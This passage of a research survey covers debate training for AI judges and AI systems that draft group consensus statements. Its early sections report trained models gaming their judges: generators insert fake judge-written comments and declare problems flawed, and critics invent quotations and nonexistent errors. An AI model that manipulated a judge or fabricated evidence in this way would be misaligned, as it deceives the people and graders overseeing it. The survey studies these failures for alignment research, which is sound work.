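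Without a critic, the generator learned to manipulate the judge. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments into its solutions as if the judge had written them. About 90% of solutions contained these fake comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and grew more superficial. With a critic, the generator didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

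The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When most solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything can still have high accuracy. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

Part of the stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two-role training from becoming erratic, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the generator. A generator that learns more slowly would presumably also learn to hack the judge more slowly, so a judge-only run at the same pace would be a fairer comparison. The higher peak is harder to explain this way. The evidence for it comes from four debate runs and three judge-only runs, and the researchers acknowledge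 that their 99.9% confidence in the difference is too high because they counted repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

In one of their failed alternatives, they gave the judge two separate solutions to the same problem and rewarded whichever one it preferred. This setup also has one winner and one loser, but as in double consultancy, neither side answers the other. The generator hacked the judge faster than it did with no rival. Rivalry alone didn't protect the judge in these experiments, and a model had to read the solution and criticise it.

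### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic also hacked the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew long, it won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers fixed this by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. They think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless the trainer restricts the players in some way. A drawback of the cap is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

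Even under the cap, the critic was only partly honest. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question.

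The researchers accept this in principle. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. After training, they use only the generator's first answer, so the method succeeds if the critic's lies still produce a better generator.

The DeepMind study compares debate with a single model in training. It includes no cooperative pair, so it doesn't show whether cooperation does better or worse than debate. ColMAD and Disagreement Resolution are instead meant for a judge who is deciding a question now and relies on what both models write. A critic that makes up quotations can mislead that judge, even if the generator turns out well after training.

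### Instructions against rewards

The same study offers the clearest support for the view that rewards influence a model's behavior more than instructions do. In most runs, the prompt cast the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost," and told it to confirm correct solutions. Another version asked only for the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved in the same adversarial, nitpicking way. They stopped confirming good work because the reward of 1 − *r* gave them nothing for it.

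Rewards also overrode bad instructions. The researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, and in some runs they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. At first the generator complied, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later in training it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy came close to that of a normally prompted generator.

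The misled critic's behavior was slower to improve. With the weakened judge, it reported nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout, and the judge kept accepting them, but the generator's accuracy still improved.

Debate doesn't account for all of this. A generator with the same bad prompt and no critic also learned to ignore the prompt, because correct solutions were an easier way to persuade the judge. The critic kept the judge reliable for longer. The researchers call prompted misbehaviour a relatively mild test and leave the harder case, a model that has learned to misbehave, for later work. A model can easily learn to ignore a prompt that conflicts with the reward, but a model with its own goal might behave well throughout training and still keep that goal.

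In a cooperative protocol, a prompt that asks for candour may work well with a model that is already fairly honest and has nothing to gain from the outcome. These results give little reason to expect the prompt to keep working once training within the protocol rewards the model for winning the judge's approval.

### Rising accuracy with worse verdicts

A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had less reassuring results. They also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. According to the DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and this got worse as training continued.

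The two findings are compatible because reinforcement learning depends on which attempts earn more reward than others. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. The critic then learns to make every solution sound wrong, which lowers the approval rates to 45% and 15%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, so its verdicts are a poor guide to whether a solution is correct. But right solutions still earn three times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so the proposer still learns to produce right ones.

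The DeepMind researchers suggest that the results differ because of the set-up. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. DeepMind used harder problems and stronger models. It also capped the critiques, after seeing much the same hacking without a cap. The two teams therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also describes the exploitation of judges as an open problem for debate training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover–estimator game and present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

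### How much the opponent's incentive adds

If a zero-sum reward makes critics useful, then a critic optimized more strongly to win should help more. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, tested this in 2026 without training any models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and a weaker model scored the exchanges. From these scores they calculated what would happen if the proposer always used the best of, say, ten solutions and the critic used the most damaging of ten critiques. This method, called best-of-N, imitates some of the effect of training and lets researchers optimize one player at a time more strongly.

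On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised the judge's ratings but lowered the solutions' accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques, instead of using an ordinary prompted critic, made almost no further difference to the proposer's accuracy on programming problems, formal proofs or visual puzzles.

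Adding a rebuttal round raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Letting the proposer think longer, with no critic or rebuttal, improved accuracy less than debate did on the programming problems and puzzles, but more than debate did on the proofs.

This weakens the argument from incentives. If a critic that isn't trying especially hard to win does as well as one that is, perhaps the judge mainly needs a second reading of the solution, which a cooperative reviewer could provide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also suggests this, since its critics were free to agree and still helped several judges.

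There are good reasons for caution, though. The main tests covered only 28 problems, and the researchers say that their method can't detect small benefits from a stronger critic. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning to save money, so critics tended to announce flaws and then retract them. Unlike long training, best-of-N also can't discover a trick that works on the judge across many problems. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, training the generator against a frozen critic did no better than training it with no critic, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning. The two results may conflict because a generator needs thousands of attempts to learn how to get past a fixed critic, and best-of-N only chooses among ten solutions.

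### The missing test of cooperation

The matching experiment for cooperation would train two models with a reward for informing the judge, then measure how honest they are and how often the judge is right. A search of work published up to December 2026 found no such study, though related work may exist under other names. Chen and colleagues only prompt models to inform the judge, rather than training them to do so.

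On questions with known answers, the reward is easy to define. Suppose a remark about the carboxylate in the chemistry example raises the judge's probability for the right answer from 25% to 57%. The trainer could reward both models with log₂(0.57/0.25), or about 1.2 bits. B would then gain from conceding the point, whereas under a constant-sum reward it would lose 0.32. If a remark about the umbrella rule instead lowered the probability from 25% to 10%, both models would lose about 1.3 bits, however persuasive the remark was.

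The trainer can calculate this reward only with an answer key, so experiments should mainly test whether the habit of informing the judge carries over to questions without one. They should also include a version rewarded directly for correct answers, since a trainer with an answer key could do that instead.

The experiment should run long enough for reward hacking to appear, since the single generator in DeepMind's study looked fine early on. It should include questions that both models initially get wrong, which Jiang and colleagues' filter removed from their test of Disagreement Resolution. Replacing one trained model with a partner that argues for a falsehood would also show whether the other gives in. A model could learn to lead a weak judge to the right answer with a simple but false argument, so assessing honesty would require checking the models' claims as well as the judge's accuracy.

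Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a theoretical reason to run such experiments. They study models that must learn the truth from a judge's verdicts and never see the true answers. In one example, the models know that the answer to every question but one is "no". On those questions, the judge upholds a "no" against an objection only if the proposer has picked the right one of two arguments, and the proposer can't know which is right. On the remaining question, the verdict always reveals the answer.

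Cooperating models make at most one mistake, because they learn what they need from the first verdict on the remaining question. In debate, an opponent can overturn a correct "no" whenever the proposer picks the wrong argument, so the best win rate a proposer can guarantee is one half. A proposer that always settles the remaining question by coin toss also wins half the time, so it plays perfectly by the worst-case standard without ever learning the answer.

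The example shows only that opposition doesn't require the proposer to learn the answer, not that it prevents learning, because a proposer that did learn the answer would meet the same standard. Lechner and colleagues also assume that the cooperating models have the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, and the hard part is producing models with that goal.

They also find that cooperation is fragile when the judge gives wrong verdicts. In another example, cooperating models make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts, if every verdict is correct. If some verdicts are wrong, the models can be forced to make at least one and a half mistakes for each wrong verdict, and that number can be much larger for harder learning problems. Lechner and colleagues call training with cooperating models promising but "underexplored".

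### Critics paid for the right verdict

The nearest thing to a cooperative reward in the DeepMind study is a side experiment in which the researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, using true answers. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying the solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend good solutions and attack bad ones, and it improved only slowly.

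The model could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones, so its difficulty was in persuading the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. The second explanation would be a problem for cooperative training with a weak judge, because a model gains little reward from informing a judge that won't update. The result covers one critic and one judge, and nobody has yet tested whether the training made the critic more honest.

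This reward also shows that the "Honest Broker" prompt was missing an incentive, because a critic that is supposed to confirm correct work must be rewarded for confirming it. The trainer can provide that reward on questions with known answers. On other questions, the trainer has only the judge's verdict, and rewarding the critic whenever the judge agrees with it would reward persuasion, whether the critic is confirming the work or criticizing it.

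Softening the contest by allowing draws has so far done no better than training without a critic, according to DeepMind's preliminary runs. Another option is to train a critic to classify solutions on questions with known answers, then use it to review solutions to questions without them. This would combine the successful part of the side experiment with the kind of critic that helped in Elasky and colleagues' tests. The generator could still learn the reviewer's weaknesses unless the trainer kept updating the reviewer with newly graded work.

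## The Habermas Machine and later systems that write group statements

A reviewer trained on graded answers cannot help with a question that has no answer key. When the chemistry department disagrees about its first-year course, only its members can decide whether a statement represents their views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a Google DeepMind system that writes such statements, and report trials involving 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

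Like a mediator who goes from room to room, the system collects each person's views privately and then proposes wording to everyone. The participants never address each other. A group statement is only worth having if it represents what the members think, and the procedure can lose some of their views at several points.

### From private opinions to a shared text

Groups usually had five members. They spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and went through these steps:

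1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The machine turned the opinions into several group statements.
3. Members rated and ranked the statements, and an election based on the rankings picked a winner.
4. Each member privately wrote a critique of the winner.
5. The machine wrote revised statements from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and the members rated and ranked those too.
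6. Members chose between the winning first statement and the winning revision.

Two language models produce each statement. Both are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, trained further on ratings and rankings from earlier participants. The larger one has 70 billion parameters and writes 16 candidate statements. The smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, reads a candidate alongside one member's opinion and scores how much that member is likely to agree.

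The scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into numbers. If a member's scores for two statements are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that the member prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). A lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Sorting the 16 scores gives a predicted ranking for that member. The machine treats the five members' predicted rankings as ballots, holds a simulated election and returns the winner. To offer the group several statements, it repeats the whole process.

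People therefore vote only on statements that have already won a predicted vote. If the smaller model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, the statement that person would have liked best may be eliminated before anyone sees it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that language models both write the statements and infer the votes that choose among them.

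### Electing a statement

Suppose the five chemists have three candidate statements. Statement A calls for teaching the exception in full in the first year, B for mentioning it briefly, and C for leaving it until the second year. Three of the chemists rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

A beats both B and C by three votes to two. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which elects any candidate that beats all the others head to head, so A wins. A rule that protects the worst-off member would pick B, because two members rank A last and nobody ranks B below second.

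Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose four people in a group of nine rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6. C's strongest chain to A is its direct victory, with a strength of 5, so A ranks above C and wins.

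One model writes all 16 candidate statements, so Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule whose result wouldn't change if some were near-copies of each other. If the five chemists each voted only for their favourite and the list contained A in two slightly different wordings, A's three supporters might split two to one, and B would tie for first place with two votes. Both wordings would still beat B by three to two in head-to-head comparisons.

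The same rule always gives a united majority its first choice, however much the rest dislike it. Any protection for the two chemists has to come from the content of the candidate statements and from the critiques.

### From strength of agreement to order of preference

The machine's predecessor combined people's predicted preferences differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, treated the predicted scores as amounts of agreement, u₁ to uₙ, and combined them with a welfare function:

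W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α controls how much weight the least satisfied members get. At α = 0, W is the ordinary mean. At α = 1 a separate formula applies, the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. Here are some invented scores for the chemists, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Each of the three | Each of the two | Mean | Root of the product | Lowest |
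|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: teach it in full | 6 | 3 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3 |
| B: mention it briefly | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| C: leave it out | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2 |

A has the higher mean and product, and B has the higher minimum score. If the two members exaggerate by scoring B at 7 and A at 1, the mean for A drops to 4.0, the mean for B rises to 5.2, and B wins on the mean. The Schulze method still elects A, because the two members' order of preference hasn't changed.

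In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the risk of exaggeration as a reason for moving to rankings. They also doubt that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed directly against another's. Members don't enter their own scores, so to exaggerate they would have to write a more heated opinion and hope that the model's scores reflect it. Rankings also have a drawback, because they give three mild preferences more weight than two strong objections.

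The choice of rule may matter less in practice than in the example. Bakker and colleagues used the mean in their main model and found that other welfare functions made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating. Perhaps the 16 candidates were too similar for the rules to pick very different ones.

### Does the statement use what people wrote?

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the model used individual members' opinions by withholding some of them from it without telling anyone. On a seven-point scale, members whose opinions were withheld rated their agreement with the statements 0.47 points lower than other members did, but they rated quality about the same. So the model did use individual opinions, and wasn't simply writing pleasant prose. But the gap is small, which suggests that much of a statement's appeal doesn't depend on whether the model has read a particular member's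 opinion.

People preferred the best of three statements from this system to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. The groups were divided on about half the questions, and on 41% of those, a statement got at least "somewhat agree" from every member.

In one example, a group was asked whether to lower speed limits. One person said yes, to reduce pollution, tyre particles and deaths. Another wanted lower limits only in built-up areas, and a third was mostly content with the limits as they were. The group statement began with "speed limits are currently appropriate", then called for stricter enforcement near schools and for teaching people how speeding affects fuel use and pollution. It kept the first person's reasons but reached the opposite conclusion. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could misrepresent the minority by presenting such a text as unanimous.

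### The trials against human mediators

The main experiments with the Habermas Machine each tested a different part of the procedure.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Main trials, three cohorts | 1,692 | Views before and after, and first statements against revisions |
| Human mediators | 439 | The machine's statements against a person's |
| Withheld critiques | 245 | Revisions written with and without the critiques |
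| Opinions only | 372 | Reading other members' opinions, with no group statement |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | The main procedure with a representative sample |

For the second experiment, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. These bonuses could raise a mediator's base pay by roughly half. In each round, the other members saw one statement by their mediator and one by the machine. This experiment had no critique round.

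Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators were amateurs, so this modest lead doesn't show how the machine would compare with professionals. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

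Another 155 people who weren't in the groups compared the statements with the opinions behind them. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The detailed results therefore don't support the one-page summary published with the paper, which lists perceived fairness as another of the machine's advantages.

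### The fall in division

Before and after each session, participants said how much they agreed with a position, such as "taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. A group split four to one scores 60, and one split three to two scores 20.

In the three main cohorts, group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. One person moving from the minority to the majority in a group of five raises the group's score by 40 points, so a gain of 8 points equals one such move in every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of groups in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

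Tessler and colleagues tested whether people converge simply because they learn what others think. They had a separate set of groups rate each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and group agreement didn't change. This is good evidence that reading other opinions isn't enough by itself, but the control also had no critique round, so it can't separate the effect of the statements from that of the critiques.

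The experiment with human mediators had no critique round either. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged to a similar extent in rounds where the human's statement won, so working from a proposed common text may matter more than who wrote it. But those groups had also read the machine's statement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human's statement.

Participants reported a smaller effect on their views than the rise in unanimity might suggest. In 60% of rounds they reported no change of view, and in 30% they said they had moved closer to the group. When asked at the end which text best expressed their current view, they picked the final group statement two thirds of the time and the opinion they had written at the start one third of the time.

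### The weight given to the minority

Tessler and colleagues also measured where each group statement stood between the two sides of a question. They used a program that turns text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line from a sentence that plainly disagrees to one that plainly agrees, and placed every opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement's position.

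Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and first statements gave them a matching weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions sit at +1 on the line and the minority's at −1, a first statement would sit at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 and a revision at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The revision is closer to the middle but still on the majority's side.

Members chose the revisions over the first statements 64% to 68% of the time. People may value whatever they have just put effort into, so Tessler and colleagues ran an experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received them for only some of the revisions. Groups ranked those revisions higher, so the content of the critiques improved the text.

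The weight is a rough measure of fairness. A text's place on the line explained about 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed with the position. The line also shows only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could sit in the right place but leave out the minority's main reason, or include that reason and reverse the conclusion, as the speed-limit statement did.

People's views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and minorities in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority.

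### Which part does the work

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see which ones matter. They found that the simulated election (the predicted rankings plus the voting rule) contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

This is evidence for using predictions about each member to choose among candidates, but not for the Schulze method in particular, because the ablation tests the predictions and the rule together, and Bakker and colleagues got similar ratings from quite different rules. In their 2022 system, choosing among candidates also increased agreement less than the extra training of the writing model did, with estimated effects of 0.12 and 0.40 respectively.

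The outcome therefore depends heavily on the smaller model's predictions. The 2026 paper warns that these may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. If so, the election would be unfair to them even though it counts every ballot equally. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted preferences and letting them correct mistakes.

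### A representative sample

Most participants came from an online platform for paid research. To reach a broader group, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss policy. The foundation found 200 people who together matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in the spring of 2023.

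Endorsement was about as high as in the other trials, and group agreement rose again. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the team could also check whether views in separate groups shifted in the same direction. They found some sign of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Shifts on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero were less certain. Views on Brexit didn't change.

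People's views may have shifted in the same direction because they were finding better reasons, or because the machine was nudging them that way. Tessler and colleagues compared groups and found no significant link between a group's statements leaning towards a position and its members moving towards it. This method relies on differences between groups, so a slant shared by every group's statements would be hard to detect. A comparison group that discussed the nine questions without the machine would have been more informative.

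### What the trials left out

The surveys came immediately before and after each session, so nobody knows whether the changes in view lasted a month or even a week.

The machine doesn't check facts. If five people share a false belief about asylum law, it can write a fluent statement of that belief that all five may endorse. Citizens' assemblies normally reduce this risk by hearing from experts, but the online assembly skipped that stage.

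Participants never had a conversation. Those in the opinions-only groups rated each other's paragraphs and couldn't reply, so the paper's summary overstates their contact when it says they "directly exchanged views". The trials therefore don't compare the machine with an ordinary discussion or a well-run one. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that face-to-face meetings may build trust and empathy that a private exchange with a machine does not, and that carrying out a policy may depend on that trust.

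The statements also didn't decide anything, so participants had little reason to misstate their views. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the system assumes sincerity. People who used it repeatedly might learn what to write to move the statement toward their own position, so the researchers call for studies of how to detect or discourage this.

### Larger groups

The largest groups in the trials had five members, which a human mediator can handle. The technology is most promising for groups too large for any mediator. But nobody is going to compare a statement with a thousand people's opinions, so a model could invent a view or drop one without anybody noticing. Tessler and colleagues describe this as a scalable oversight problem. One remedy they mention is to have AI models criticise or debate the statement, so a cooperative system might need an adversarial one to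 check its output.

They are more hopeful about working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would combine these statements in batches of ten, then combine the ten results. Every stage is small enough for a person to inspect. But if each table has one dissenter and omits that person's view from its statement, the views of 100 people are lost before the second stage. The team hasn't yet tested the idea on real groups.

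### Building fairness into each word

The Habermas Machine writes whole statements, then looks for a fair one. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead apply a fairness rule during writing. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of making choices one after another.) They represent each person with a language model prompted with that person's opinion. At every step, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

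Suppose the draft so far reads "The first-year course should". A model of one of the three chemists gives "teach" a probability of 0.6, "mention" 0.3 and "omit" 0.1. A model of another gives "teach" 0.1, "mention" 0.6 and "omit" 0.3. A rule that favors the least satisfied person chooses "mention", because its lowest probability is 0.3, while the lowest for each of the other words is 0.1. For a whole statement, each person's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and the program tries to maximize the lowest score. Since the best first word can lead to a bad sentence, the program uses beam search, which keeps several partial drafts and drops the worst as it proceeds.

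Blair and Larson can't guarantee that this finds the fairest single statement, but they do have a fairness guarantee for a lottery over statements. If three chemists care only about A and two care only about B, their method gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. The two who want B make up 40% of the group, and they couldn't do better if they controlled 40% of the probability themselves. Under the Schulze method, B would have had no chance. But a department needs one policy, and a lottery would sometimes impose the minority's choice. The calculation also requires a list of every possible statement, and even with only two options per token, a 50-token text has about 10¹⁵ versions.

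### More candidates, and who does the scoring

Blair and Larson compare single statements by their perplexity for the person each one fits worst. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model of that person is choosing among at each token, so lower is better. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, beam search averaged 2.9, the best of four ordinary drafts 6.4, a rebuilt Habermas Machine 9.7, and the original machine's statements 15.7.

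Another test varied the number of candidates, using a prompted version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, as the rebuilt Habermas Machine. For best-of-N, the same model wrote the drafts, and the program kept the one with the lowest perplexity for the worst-off person.

| Candidates | Rebuilt Habermas Machine | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 6.9 |
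| 50 | 15.6 | 7.4 |

Giving the rebuilt machine more candidate statements did not clearly improve its results, while best-of-N kept improving up to about 20 candidates. This is limited evidence about the original machine, which has a specially trained model to predict rankings that the rebuilt version lacks. The comparison also favours best-of-N, because it picks its winner by the same measure that the test reports. An election has a different aim, and in the example of the five chemists it would keep electing A however many more candidates it had. A would still score badly with the two chemists who dislike it.

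Beam search lost much of its lead when a separate model, GPT-4.1, ranked six methods on each person's behalf. On a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), the least satisfied person's rank averaged 3.3 for the best of 50 drafts, 5.1 for beam search and 5.4 for the rebuilt Habermas Machine.

People didn't rate any of these statements, but Blair and Larson checked their general approach against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The match was better when the model was given more of a person's opinion, though they describe the correlation as still somewhat low even with the full opinion.

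Perplexity may also favour bland statements. In a test with the opinions of 41 people on improving life in Bowling Green, Kentucky, beam search produced a statement about housing, public transport, mental health, roads and being welcoming to everyone, which scored 3.3 (lower is better). The rebuilt machine's statement mentioned traffic cameras, tenants' rights, arts education and support for refugees, and scored 14.1. A specific proposal scores worse because it is harder to predict from other people's opinions, but it may be what the person who suggested it cares about most.

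### Habermolt and AI representatives

In all these systems, people write their own opinions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI writes the opinions too. An AI agent interviews a user and keeps notes on the user's views. At regular intervals, it joins deliberations without asking the user, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement and recalculates the result whenever something changes. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

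The Habermas Machine predicts how participants will vote, but the participants still cast the votes themselves. On Habermolt, the agents' rankings decide the outcome, and users have to notice and correct any mistakes afterwards.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes on users resembled each other more than opinions written after an interview with the user on the topic. The average similarity within a deliberation was 0.745 for opinions from notes and 0.649 for opinions from interviews, where 1 means identical in meaning. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Opinions from agents running on outside systems, which presumably use a wider mix of models, were just as similar to each other. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the underlying model's typical output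 on a topic instead of the agent's information about its user. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users who agree to an interview may already have more distinctive views.

Similarity is an indirect sign of misrepresentation. Low and colleagues cite a more direct standard from earlier work by Jarrett and colleagues, under which an agent represents a person faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached had the person taken part. That standard can still miss errors. For example, the agent of one of the two dissenting chemists might wrongly rank the statements A, B, C. Statement A would then win by four to one instead of three to two. Because A wins either way, the agent meets the standard even though it voted against its user's wishes.

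Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement from the opinions in ten deliberations. Two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented each agent's profile and opinion, and how specific a plan it offered.

| Method | Preferred to a simple summary, by GPT and Claude judges | Specificity out of 5, by GPT and Claude judges |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's election | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
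| One model told to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |

They conclude that representative statements tend to be vague, and that a text naming an actor or a deadline loses some agents' support. The averages fit that conclusion, but the judges disagreed sharply about the specific statements. The GPT judge rated them much worse at representing agents than a simple summary, and the Claude judge rated them much better. Neither judge could ask the users, and a statement that suits an agent perfectly still misrepresents the user if the agent has misread them.

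Users could catch such mistakes, since the site lets them edit anything their agents produce and emails them an action to review each week. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. A correction usually updates the agent's notes, which changes what the agent writes later. Opinions it has already submitted to other deliberations stay the same unless the user finds and fixes each one, so users whose agents take part in more deliberations have more to check.

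## Whether agreement is the right aim on moral and philosophical questions

Habermolt and the Habermas Machine both measure success by endorsement. On moral questions, nobody has an answer key to show whether a widely endorsed statement is right or whether the winner of a debate deserved to win. Philosophers debated whether opposition is a good way to handle such questions long before language models existed. In *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, first published in 1983, Moulton (2003) criticised what she called the Adversary Method.

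### The Adversary Method

In this method, a philosopher makes a general claim, opponents look for counterexamples, and the claim's defender answers them. Only deductive reasoning counts, meaning reasoning whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. How the philosopher arrived at the claim and how it fits with her other beliefs are considered irrelevant. Supporters say that a claim that survives the strongest opposition has passed the most objective test available, and that any gentler test would give the claim an advantage.

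Moulton objects to making the adversary method the standard for all philosophical reasoning, though she has little objection to it as one procedure among many. She argues that people also reason to work something out for themselves, to explore an idea with someone who mostly agrees, or to address someone who has no view yet, and that these purposes may call for quite different lines of thought.

Her main example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion, which she calls excellent. Thomson grants her opponents that a fetus is a person, then asks the reader to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who has a kidney disease and will die unless he stays connected for nine months. Surely you may unplug yourself, Thomson argues, so the wrongness of abortion doesn't follow from the fetus being a person.

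The argument works as a reply to that opponent, but it removes only one argument against abortion and leaves open whether abortion is wrong. To build the analogy, Thomson had to leave out much of what a pregnant woman considers when deciding, such as how the pregnancy began, what kind of life the child would have, and what she owes other people. An analogy that kept all these features, and how they affect each other, might just be another case of the same problem.

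Surviving objections doesn't make a view the best one. A counterexample can rule out one claim without giving any reason to believe another, and two incompatible theories may both survive every objection anyone has thought of. Vague theories are especially likely to survive. Moulton describes "programmatic" claims, which come with a few examples and a promise to fill in the details later, so their defenders can put off every objection until then. She thinks some of these theories were never refuted, and that philosophers dropped them because nobody worked out the details.

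The method also affects which views get attention. Moral philosophers write for an imagined egoist, and theorists of knowledge write for a sceptic. Philosophers put much more effort into proving that free will exists than into explaining what it would be. Because opponents attack one claim at a time, they must temporarily accept most of the system they reject. Even if they win, the other side can often find a new argument for the same conclusion.

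### Opposing a claim and opposing a person

Other philosophers think some opposition is unavoidable. In *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, Govier (2021) revisits her 1999 distinction between minimal and ancillary adversariality. On her account, anyone who argues for a claim is committed to rejecting whatever is incompatible with it. This is minimal adversariality, and it requires no hostility. Arguers can avoid ancillary adversariality, which includes name-calling, dogmatism and attacks on a distorted version of what somebody said.

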